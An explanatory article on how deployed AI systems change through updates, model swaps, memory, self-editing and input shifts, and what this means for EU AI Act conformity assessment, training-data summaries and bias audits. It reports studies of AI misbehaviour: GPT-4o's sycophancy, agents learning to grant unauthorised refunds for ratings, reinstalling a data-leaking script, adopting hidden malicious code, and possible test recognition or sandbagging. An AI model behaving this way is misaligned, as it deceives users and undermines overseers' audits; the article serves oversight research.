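# Limits of dataset provenance, explainability and bias audits for AI systems that change after deployment

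## What the compliance instruments certify and what they assume

In a conformity assessment, a provider or an outside body shows that a product meets legal requirements before it is sold or used. The European Union applies this procedure to products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, and its 2024 AI Act extended it to AI systems that pose a high risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as an employer screening applicants. The provider is responsible for the assessment even if another firm designed or produced the system, as the *Conformity assessment guideline* (2025) from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, notes.

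Assessors work largely from documents and test results, which describe the system at the time of examination. Many AI systems change afterwards, because the provider updates them or because they store data from use. Lawyers and engineers disagree about how much of the earlier evidence still applies after such changes.

### Who assesses, and against what

*Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) sets out seven requirements for a high-risk system. The provider needs a risk management system, suitable data for training and testing, technical documentation, automatic logging, clear information for deployers, a way for people to oversee the system, and adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements include both properties of the system's behaviour, such as accuracy, which an update can change quickly, and activities of the provider,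 such as risk management, which can continue while the product changes.

A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. European standards bodies draw up these technical specifications at the Commission's request. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard, on quality management. Partly for that reason, the EU postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

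In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a software company sells employers a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. The company pays a large AI developer for access to the tool's underlying language model, a general-purpose model that companies can build into many different systems. The software company is the provider, each employer is a deployer, and the AI developer is the model supplier. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The tool may still be high-risk if a recruiter makes the final decision. Angene (2026) reports in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that the Commission's draft guidelines treat a tool as potentially high-risk if it materially influences the decision.

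The provider of this hiring tool assesses its own compliance. *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, prescribes "internal control" for employment systems, with no outside body involved. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's terms and examines its technical documentation against the requirements. It then checks that the documentation matches its design process and its post-market monitoring, which is its duty to collect and review evidence on the system after putting it on the market. If these checks succeed, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, which AESIA describes as an indicator of conformity and not a test of it. The provider may then sell the tool throughout the EU.

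Other systems go to a notified body, a public or private organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments. A provider of biometric systems may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own common specifications, so while these are missing it must use a notified body. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and afterwards monitors the management system. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) write from inside Germany's national accreditation body, which vets the competence and impartiality of assessors. They note the standing criticism that the notified body has a contract with the company it judges.

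Outside assessors do not always check the same things. Jacobs and colleagues found that for AI in some regulated products, the older sectoral procedures do not require audits or surveillance of quality management. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending regulation, now adds both requirements.

The two routes also produce different documents. A notified body issues a certificate, which under the European Commission's *Article 44* is valid for at most four years for listed uses such as biometrics and five for regulated products, and can be extended only after a re-assessment. The hiring tool instead has a declaration, which the provider must keep available to the authorities for ten years, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 47 EU Declaration of Conformity*. That requirement sets no date for reassessing the tool. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) objects that nothing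 in the Act fixes how long a claim of conformity holds, which is fair for the hiring tool's declaration but too strong for certificates. Even for the declaration there is one exception, because the Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change not foreseen in the first assessment that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose (the use for which the provider specifies the system).

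### The three instruments

A training-data record, also called dataset provenance, documents where a model's training data came from, how its developers selected, filtered and labelled it, and what gaps are known. An assessor, an authority or a company building on the model can use the record without seeing the data. The form owes much to *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018 and modelled on the data sheets that accompany electronic components. At about the same time, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which are short reports on a finished model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. The hiring tool needs two training-data records, one for the data used to adapt it and one for the language model. The software company can describe whatever past applications it used to adapt the tool, but it depends on the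 supplier for the language model's record. Serban and colleagues explain that EU law requires such suppliers to publish a summary of their training content and to give documentation to the companies that build on their models.

A post hoc explanation is an account of why a model gave an output, produced afterwards by the model itself or by a separate method. For a scored job application, the explanation is either a list of weighted features (long experience raised the score, a gap in employment lowered it) or a paragraph of prose. A recruiter may use it to decide whether to trust a ranking, and a rejected applicant may use it to contest one. The European Commission gives hiring as an example, noting that if nobody can find out why a system reached a result, it is hard to tell whether it put someone at an unfair disadvantage. The weighted lists come from feature-attribution methods. LIME,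 from 2016, makes many small changes to the input and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. SHAP, from 2017, uses the Shapley value from game theory to credit each feature with its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added.

A bias audit measures whether a system's outputs differ between groups of people. The auditor needs a set of applications, the tool's decisions on them, and each applicant's sex, ethnicity or other group. The report usually centres on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If the tool advances 120 of 400 men and 100 of 400 women, the rates are 30% and 25%, and the ratio for women is 0.83. The measure comes from American employment-discrimination practice, where federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. The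 tool in this example passes narrowly, because the ratio would be 0.79 if it advanced five fewer women. Employers rely on the report when they buy a tool or defend their use of it, and regulators and claimants use it to challenge that use. The AI Act does not prescribe a separate bias audit, and its assessment covers bias mainly through the rules on data.

### From the test to the day of use

All of this evidence is static, meaning that somebody gathers it from one version of a system at one time, $t_0$, and others rely on it at a later time, $t_1$. Suppose an auditor tests the hiring tool in March, and an employer cites the audit to a rejected applicant in November. The employer needs a conclusion about the tool's behaviour in November, but the auditor measured it in March.

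Whether the one supports the other depends on what produces the behaviour. For a tool like this, there are five components:

- the weights, which are the numbers that the language model acquired in training;
- the surrounding software and instructions, including the standing prompt in which the provider sets out how to rank;
- the memory, meaning text or other data that the tool stores from past use and reads in later tasks, such as notes on candidates whom a recruiter liked;
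- the tools that the model can call, for instance a web search or a database of qualifications;
- the inputs, here the job descriptions and the applications.

In symbols, behaviour at time $t$ is

$$B_t = f(W_t, S_t, M_t, U_t, X_t),$$

with $W$ for weights, $S$ for software and instructions, $M$ for memory, $U$ for tools and $X$ for inputs. The March audit establishes some property of $B_{t_0}$, say an impact ratio of at least 0.8. It supports the same conclusion about $B_{t_1}$ only if each component has stayed as it was or has moved within limits that the test covered. If one of them has moved further, the ratio may still be above 0.8, but the March audit is no longer a good reason to think so.

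Inputs always change. November's applicants were not in the March sample, so applying the audit to them means assuming that they resemble the people who were, as in any sample survey. For the other four components, a typical test covers only one setting, such as one set of weights or one prompt. Even a slightly reworded prompt is then outside what was tested until someone tests how much the wording matters.

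The three instruments depend on different sets of these components. A training-data record concerns only the weights. If it was accurate, it will always be accurate about those weights, but people may wrongly assume that the product still runs on them. An explanation of one ranking depends on everything that went into that ranking. An audit depends on all five components, including the mix of people who apply.

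Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, treat the same inference as a matter of confidence. They write $\mathrm{Conf}(D \mid E)$ for the calibrated confidence that evidence $E$ warrants a decision $D$, such as keeping the hiring tool in service. The decision is justified only while that confidence exceeds a threshold $\tau(D)$, which they set higher where mistakes cost more. Without fresh evidence the confidence falls, and they sketch the fall as exponential:

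$$\mathrm{Conf}(D \mid E(t)) \approx \mathrm{Conf}_0 \, e^{-\lambda (t - t_0)}.$$

The evidence has a shelf life of $\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln(\mathrm{Conf}_0/\tau)$, the time confidence takes to fall to the threshold. If confidence starts at 0.95 and the threshold is 0.80, the shelf life is about 17 months at a decay rate of 0.01 a month and less than two months at a rate of 0.1. Srivastava and Sah suggest that a stable classifier in a steady environment may keep its warrant for years, while an agent built on a generative model in a shifting market may need re-certification within weeks.

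The numbers in that calculation are invented, and the curve is only a heuristic, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also notes that real decay often comes in jumps, which seem more realistic for the hiring tool. If the supplier replaces the model on a Tuesday, the March audit is nearly as informative on the Monday before as it was in April, but much less informative on the Wednesday after.

Srivastava and Sah's account shows, as the five components alone do not, that some providers and deployers could find out that their evidence had lapsed and others could not. They imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model, each with 94% accuracy on its own patients. One introduced the model through a randomised rollout, logs every case in which a clinician overrides it and monitors for drift. The other has just the accuracy figure. A year later, only the first can tell whether 94% is still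 roughly right.

### Two theses about change

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that both assessment routes, internal control and the notified body, presuppose an assessment at one point in time, of a system whose behaviour the assessor can test and show to remain within limits. A system that keeps learning after sale does not meet that assumption. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) makes a related argument about AI that developers use inside their own companies, where many small changes may each look immaterial and none prompts a reassessment. *ARC* (2026), which is about robots, contrasts such systems with older goods, for which a one-time assessment is adequate because they do not change between production and use. If these arguments are right, static evidence misses systems that change in use, and a provider can hold a complete file on a version of a hiring tool that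 no employer still runs. The arguments rest on the wording of rules and the design of systems, and how often deployed systems leave their tested limits is a separate empirical question.

The opposing view is that the rules already provide for change and that much static evidence lasts. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes to a learning system that the provider specified in advance. Certificates expire, and even a company that assesses itself has to check its monitoring arrangements. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* itself notes that the EU's Code of Practice calls for evaluations throughout the life of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Some evidence also has little reason to expire, because a dataset's origin doesn't change and a provider can freeze a version of its tool, including the prompt, for as long as the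 supplier keeps the underlying model available.

Much of the disagreement about the hiring tool is over whether a new prompt or model counts as a substantial modification, and whether the provider or the employer would notice if the rankings shifted without such a modification.

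## How deployed systems come to behave differently

Whether anyone notices a shift in the hiring tool's rankings depends a good deal on its cause. The provider swaps the language model by decision and on a known date, but a tool that has been saving notes on the candidates recruiters liked may shift without any such decision or date. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 2022 interviews with 26 engineers, auditors and researchers, traces change in AI systems to accident, to occasional updates, and to design, where developers build a system to keep learning. An assessor also needs to know which component changed, how quickly, and whether the change left a record. Seven routes of change differ enough on these points to need separate treatment.

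### Updates under an unchanged name

A provider can retrain a model or rewrite its system prompt without changing the model's name. The resulting change in the model's outputs under the same name is called version drift. The provider alone decides whether to make the switch, which takes hours or days, and customers may have no sign of it except different answers.

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in May 2024. Within a year, the company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, all under the same name, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update that it rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

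OpenAI explains that developers train a model by giving it a prompt, scoring its responses with several reward signals, and adjusting the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model handled memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' clicks sometimes favour agreeable answers.

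The update generally scored well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, and the company went with the positive results. By Sunday 27 April, it had changed its mind after seeing how the model behaved in early use. It amended the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, at least three configurations were called GPT-4o: the old model, the new model, and the new model with an amended system prompt. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

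OpenAI had fresh test results for the exact version it released, but it missed the fault because none of the tests checked for it. Retesting after every update therefore protects only the properties that somebody has thought to measure. The episode also supports monitoring systems in use, since OpenAI found the fault within about three days. But it had hundreds of millions of users to learn from, and a firm that sells a hiring tool to forty employers would probably have taken much longer.

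OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes included too little about what had changed. Customers would have had little information for judging whether an old test still applied.

Earlier measurements of version drift are now mostly of historical interest. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions and found that GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. Critics replied that a change in how the model tended to answer could explain much of the fall without any loss of ability. That is a fair point about capability, but it does little to solve the problem for auditors, because they measure the model's answers.

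Business customers can often avoid this kind of drift by choosing a dated version of a model, at least until the supplier retires it.

### A different model behind the product

Product drift occurs when the model behind a name or service is replaced or retired. The hiring tool keeps its brand, screens and perhaps its prompt, but an entirely new set of weights does the ranking. The model supplier may force the change by retiring the old model, or the provider may choose it because a newer model is cheaper or better. The provider may only need to edit one line of a configuration file. It will have a record of that edit, but the employer may never see the record.

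An experiment designed for another purpose shows how much a system's behaviour can change when only its model is replaced. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a test in which eleven models received the same forty sets of stored experiences, each followed by a new request. In the customer-service cases, ten of the models responded unsafely at least 90% of the time, for instance by offering unauthorised refunds, while the eleventh, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never responded unsafely. A provider that switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to one of the others would have lost the behaviour it had tested, even though its software and memory stayed the same. Switching in the other direction would have been a large improvement, which is one reason to treat a model replacement as a gap in the evidence rather than presume that it causes harm.

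### Weights that keep learning

In continual learning, a system updates a model's weights using data it receives during use. The provider decides once to turn the process on, and after that the data determine each change. Updates may come in batches, several times a day, or in principle after every interaction. Unless the provider saves the weights and the data used at each update, nobody can later reconstruct the version that ranked a particular applicant.

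Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025, in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, that no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model able to update itself through everyday use. His nearest example was Tab, a model that the coding-assistant company Cursor updated several times a day. Cursor retrained Tab frequently but still controlled each release. Wilf-Townsend also noted that if every customer's use altered the weights, there would be at least as many models as users, and an audit of the model as first sold would soon describe none of them.

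There has been some progress since then, but it is limited. In June 2026 the machine-vision company MVTec released a continual-learning feature for adapting models to changing production environments (Automation World, *Deep Learning Software Upgrade*, 2026). *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical agents, described self-improvement in the clinic as an aspiration rather than a solved capability. In November Jiajun Fan and colleagues presented a language model with 27 billion parameters that can adjust its own weights. Downes, in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), thought the work might come to be seen as a major turning point. However, Fan and colleagues tested the model by giving it a damaged version of itself to repair, which does not show that it could learn safely from thousands of recruiters.

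None of these is the general-purpose release that Wilf-Townsend had in mind. On this evidence, some specialised products use continual learning in late 2026, but for large language models it is still a laboratory result. Brecker and colleagues interviewed experts who said that firms often left a system unchanged after launch because they feared retraining would make it worse. Those interviews are four years old, but experiments support the firms' fear.

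Some of that support comes from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that has unintended and harmful results. The researchers tested models before and after self-training, in which a model generates its own exercises and learns from attempting them. In one method, a single model alternated between inventing coding problems and solving them. Every model trained on data it had generated itself became less safe on standard tests, although the exercises contained nothing overtly harmful. When the researchers repeated the training on two models and measured safety every ten steps for 200 steps, it declined gradually. A round of corrective safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its rate before self-training.

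Learning from users carries a related risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes an experiment in which models were retrained on conversations that simulated users had rated highly. When those users had biased preferences, the retrained models more often contradicted their own answers to neutral questions. Real users would be more varied, but the result resembles the GPT-4o episode closely enough to suggest that user approval is a poor training signal when used without other checks.

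### Memory and retrieved documents

An agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in steps and calls software tools. Many agents save notes on finished tasks and search them when a similar task comes up. The software adds the matching notes to the model's input, so the prompt differs from the one an auditor tested, even though the weights stay the same. Retrieved documents change the prompt in the same way. If the hiring tool looks up an employer's recruitment policy before ranking, anybody who edits that policy also changes the tool's behaviour, probably without thinking of it as a change to an AI system.

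An agent's memory can make it less safe even when the notes stored there look harmless. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent complete three rounds of ordinary software repairs and summarise the strategies that had worked, then asked it for malicious code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the summaries and 54.4% with them. The share of requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so it failed at many of the requests it no longer refused.

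The same team followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds, testing it with ten requests after every ten rounds. It behaved safely until the test at round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund some rounds earlier, received a high rating, and from then on treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. An auditor who tested the agent at round 50 would have correctly found it safe, but that finding would have been out of date ten rounds later. A single customer was enough to cause this change, whereas self-training had reduced safety gradually.

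Later work has reproduced the effect in some newer models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* repeated the stored-experience test from the 2025 study, in which the researchers write the past episodes by hand and then pose a new request. For GPT-5.2, adding the memory raised unsafe responses from 0% to 100% in customer service and from 0% to 50% in medicine, but left finance at 0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 0% throughout. In sales, most of the models behaved unsafely in 40% to 80% of cases without any memory, whereas Shao and colleagues had found no unsafe behaviour without it, so the memory does not explain all of the sales result. Each percentage rests on only about ten cases, because the test spread forty cases over four fields.

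One might suspect that the extra text simply distracts the model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested that explanation. They let agents built on seven models gather experience from harmless tasks alone, and then measured how often the agents carried out harmful requests. For five of the models they also ran a control in which they removed the experience and lengthened the instructions by the same amount. These are the results for three of them on a set of harmful web-browsing tasks:

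| Model | No experience | With experience | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

The added length had almost no effect, so the content of the experience must account for most of the rise. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and concluded that agents learn from records of completed tasks how to proceed, but seldom when to stop. Retrieving more records at once made the problem worse. Adding records of refusals helped, but the agents also refused harmless requests.

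Simple precautions recover some of the loss. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. Memory is also easier to audit than weights because people can read it. If the provider keeps dated copies and logs which entries the system retrieved for each decision, an investigator can reconstruct what stored text the model was given. Without that log, the investigator can tell only which entries the system might have used.

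### Agents that edit their own instructions and tools

Some agents go further and rewrite the files that govern them. They revise their standing instructions, save procedures as reusable "skills", or write small programs for later use. The provider decides what the agent may edit, and the agent's update procedure makes the edits, often between tasks. Providers permit this because it improves performance. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) found that self-editing raised the share of later tasks that agents completed from 35.7% to 47.2%.

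The modified agents also failed in ways that unmodified agents did not. Das and colleagues built a simulated personal assistant with access to one fictional user's email, calendar, health and financial records. Ordinary requests first gave the agent reasons to become quicker or more thorough. The researchers then froze its files and gave it tasks in which the new habits might do harm. One agent, for example, had written a tool that removed sensitive details only if the caller requested it, whereas removal had previously been the default.

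The researchers revised each task up to five times to find versions that the self-edited agent failed and its unmodified counterpart passed. On the 720 selected tests, the edited agents failed 316 times, while the unmodified ones never failed because of how the tests were selected. Across all 3,435 candidate tasks, the edited agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and the unmodified ones 833 times (24%). This eight-point gap is a better guide to the size of the effect, though the search also pushed these tasks towards failure. Neither figure estimates how often an assistant would fail in ordinary use.

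Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate misuse in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, running agents through sequences of 21 tasks, nine of them malicious. In one illustration, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends configuration files to an outside address, and to save it as the team's standard. Much later, somebody asks for the standard setup, and the agent installs the leaking script again. To isolate the effect of saved skills, the researchers erased everything else before the last three tasks, which were all harmless. They tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method. All saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved one in the final tasks, and 15 went on to cause harm there.

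When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the final tasks fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. Their agents received harmless requests in those final tasks and rarely did damage unless somebody had earlier taught them a harmful procedure. Zhao and colleagues instead tested agents on harmful requests, and found that harmless experience alone made them more willing to comply. Routine use may therefore make the hiring tool more willing to carry out a recruiter's improper request, but is less likely to make it misbehave when the request is proper.

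Agents' behavior can also change through the tools they write or borrow. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks, in which a tool written for a harmless first task might be unsafe in a similar but more sensitive second one. Averaged over eight models, the second task ended unsafely 65.5% of the time. In the 2026 rerun, the rates for newer models ranged from 24% to 56%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had passed the memory test without a fault, had a rate of 40%, so passing one of these tests is evidently weak evidence of passing the others. The rerun also offered agents public code in which the researchers had hidden malicious instructions, and every model adopted the code more than 80% of the time. A plain safety reminder cut that rate from 86% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 88% to 87% for Kimi K2.

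An edit that looks harmless can also make a system less safe. Shao and colleagues used an automatic procedure to improve an agent's workflow for writing code, judging it by performance alone. The resulting workflow produced three answers independently and combined them, which few reviewers would question. But the agent's refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful.

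A provider that keeps every version of its files can find edits by comparing the versions line by line. This may not be enough, because altered lines can look harmless but cause harm when run, as in the workflow example. Das and colleagues had a similar problem when they monitored agents' written reasoning, which exposed about 90% of harmful outputs after changes to instructions or memory but only 55% after changes to tools.

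All of these experiments were run in test environments, and in several, researchers used their own scenarios or search procedures to elicit failures. The experiments show that the mechanism exists in many models and that its strength varies greatly from model to model. No one has measured how often it operates in products people use.

### New inputs and feedback loops

A system can also become less accurate even if no part of it changes. Brecker and colleagues describe a prediction model at Instacart, an American grocery-delivery service, that had passed an assessment as reliable. In March 2020 its accuracy fell from 93% to 61% because the start of the Covid-19 pandemic had abruptly changed what customers bought. Brecker and colleagues also cite the property company Zillow, whose algorithm overestimated the value of the houses the company was buying because nobody had adjusted it to a changing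 market. Zillow lost $304 million and closed the operation in November 2021.

Nobody decides to make this kind of change, and it may take days, as at Instacart, or years. Version records don't show it. The evidence is in the inputs, if the provider logs them, and in outcomes, which may not be known until later. An employer, for example, learns only after months whether a new hire was a good choice, and seldom learns anything about the people it rejected.

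Audit results can move for the same reason. Suppose the hiring tool advances 40% of applicants who hold a certain certificate and 20% of those who don't, whatever their sex. If half the men and half the women in March hold the certificate, both groups have a selection rate of 30% and the impact ratio is 1.0. By November a recruitment campaign has attracted many more women, of whom only a tenth hold it. The women's rate is now

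$$0.1 \times 40\% + 0.9 \times 20\% = 22\%,$$

and if the men's rate is still 30%, the ratio has dropped to 0.73. The tool treats each individual exactly as it did in March, yet it now falls below the 0.8 threshold.

A deployed system can help change its own inputs. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that users adapt to a system's outputs and that such feedback loops can amplify bias. If a hiring tool ranks career-changers low, recruiters will interview few of them. Next year's record of successful employees will contain few career-changers, and if the provider retrains the tool on that record, the tool will have even less evidence for ranking them high. A loop can also form without retraining, once applicants discover which phrases score well and begin to use them.

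Assessors can prepare for some of this by testing on varied or simulated data, but they cannot collect future data in advance. One auditor interviewed by Brecker and colleagues said that, for social and economic data, all one can do is monitor the inputs between measurements.

### Behaviour under test

Finally, a model may detect from its input that it is being tested and respond differently than in ordinary use, even if neither the system nor the world around it has changed. Even a recent audit would then describe only the model's behaviour under audit. Recent evidence is mixed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes an experiment in which models judged the safety of their own outputs in monitored and unmonitored stages, on the premise that their results in the evaluation stage would affect how soon development could continue. The researchers compared the two stages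 for signs of strategic mislabelling and found no overt problem. Their earlier work had shown that models can lower their test scores to a chosen level when instructed to, but not that they do so unprompted. A sensible auditor would make tests resemble real use as closely as possible and compare the results with logs from ordinary use.

### The seven routes compared

The last column of the table assumes ordinary record-keeping, which a provider can improve on if it chooses.

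| Route | What physically changes | Who decides | How fast | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update under an unchanged name | Weights, standing prompt or both | The model's provider | Hours to days | Internal version records, sometimes release notes |
| Replacement of the model | The entire set of weights | The supplier, by retiring a model, or the product's provider | At once, often after notice | A dated configuration change that deployers may not see |
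| Continual learning | Weights, in small steps | The provider switches it on; data from use determine each step | Several times a day or faster | Little, unless the provider saves each version and its data |
| Memory and retrieved documents | Stored text that enters the prompt | Users, editors of the documents, and the software that saves notes | From one task to the next | Readable text, but often no log of what the system retrieved |
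| Self-editing | Instructions, skills, tools or code | The agent's update procedure, within limits that the provider sets | From one task to the next | Edited files, comparable only if somebody keeps old versions |
| Changed inputs and feedback loops | Nothing in the system; the people, markets or data that it meets | Nobody | Days to years | Shifts in logged inputs and, later, in outcomes |
| Test recognition | Nothing | Nobody | From one input to the next | None in version records; possibly a gap between test results and logs from use |

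## Training-data records and what they can establish

Most of these changes do not alter the training data, so nobody can detect them from a training-data record. It is doubtful that anyone could have accurately predicted the hiring tool's rankings from that record even on the first day.

### What the rules require

Article 10 of the AI Act governs the data behind high-risk systems, so it applies to the hiring tool itself. The provider must document where its data came from, why any personal data was originally collected, and how it labelled, cleaned and enriched the data. It must also state its assumptions about what the data measure, examine the data for bias, act on any bias it finds and identify gaps. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, given the intended purpose. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*,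 Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider this standard difficult to meet, but not impossible, because it includes qualifiers such as "sufficiently".

The article addresses a system's later use in one respect. When the provider examines its data for bias, it must pay particular attention to cases in which a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as when a tool's rankings shape next year's hiring records. But the duty concerns data for training, validation and testing. The results go into the technical documentation, which authorities can demand but applicants cannot. These requirements do not apply to hiring tools until December 2027.

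The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending act known as the Digital Omnibus, widened an exception that lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The exception originally covered only providers of high-risk systems. It now also covers deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems, where the processing is strictly necessary. This gives an employer a legal basis, which the original Act did not provide, for using such data to check how the tool treats different ethnic groups.

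The supplier of the tool's language model has a separate duty to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) prescribes a three-part form. The first part identifies the provider and the model version, and gives the types of data, their approximate size, the languages and the latest collection date. The second covers the sources, which may be public datasets, licensed or other private datasets, scraped web pages, user data, or synthetic data generated by other models. In the third, the provider describes how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

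The required detail varies with the source. For text, the provider ticks one of three size bands: under 1 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. It must name a public dataset only if that dataset makes up more than 3% of the public data of that type used in training. For scraped material, it must name its crawlers and list the top 10% of web domains by volume, with a lower threshold for small companies. For licensed data, it need only say that licences exist and what type of data they cover. It does not have to give the proportions in which it mixed its sources. The Commission presents these limits as a balance between trade secrets and the interests of people whose rights are at stake.

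The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office has had power to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rule also covers retraining. A provider that trains a model further on data outside the summary must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data make a material difference.

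California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) counts twelve required topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and kinds of data points, licensing and copyright status, personal information, cleaning, collection dates and synthetic data. A developer must post the summary before each release and before each update that materially changes what the system does or how well it performs, including by retraining or fine-tuning. The statute's definition of training, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, also covers testing and validation by the developer.

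AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. Shen and colleagues expect enforcement under the state's Unfair Competition Law, where civil penalties reach $2,500 per violation. They point out that an honest disclosure may expose a developer to a far costlier copyright suit, which gives it a reason to stay vague. xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued over the law on 29 December 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, and argues that California is compelling it to speak and to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law for the company, and criticised its "generalizations and hypotheticals" in the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI. The appeal concerns only temporary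 relief, and the duty to publish remains in effect meanwhile.

### What providers have published

Compliance with the EU rule began slowly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller organisations, and a Microsoft document that resembled the template but did not claim to follow it. They scored all five on 242 points, grouped under transparency (clear, complete, consistent and correct information) and usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it). The summary for the Swiss Apertus models scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%.

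Enforcement has since led developers to publish many more summaries. Two of those authors belong to the AI Accountability Lab, a Dublin research group that runs a public tracker called *GPAI Training Transparency*. By early December 2026, the lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64. It also listed 46 models that it thought needed a summary but had none. Small and open projects still do best. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and most of the other large developers' grades are similar.

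Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, gives the size of the training data as more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and one crawler, which collected pages from March 2024 to July 2026. It confirms that Anthropic also used licensed data, physical texts it had acquired, synthetic data, and chats from users who had allowed it. The template asks for web domains, but the summary describes kinds of site and mentions endings such as .com and .org. An illustrator could learn the crawler's name from the summary and block it in future, but could not find out whether the model had trained on a particular drawing.

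The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reported that no provider had said which websites it crawled. Most providers that used Common Crawl didn't give the version, although each version contains different pages. Some providers said only that they "may" filter illegal content, which doesn't establish whether they did so for the model in question.

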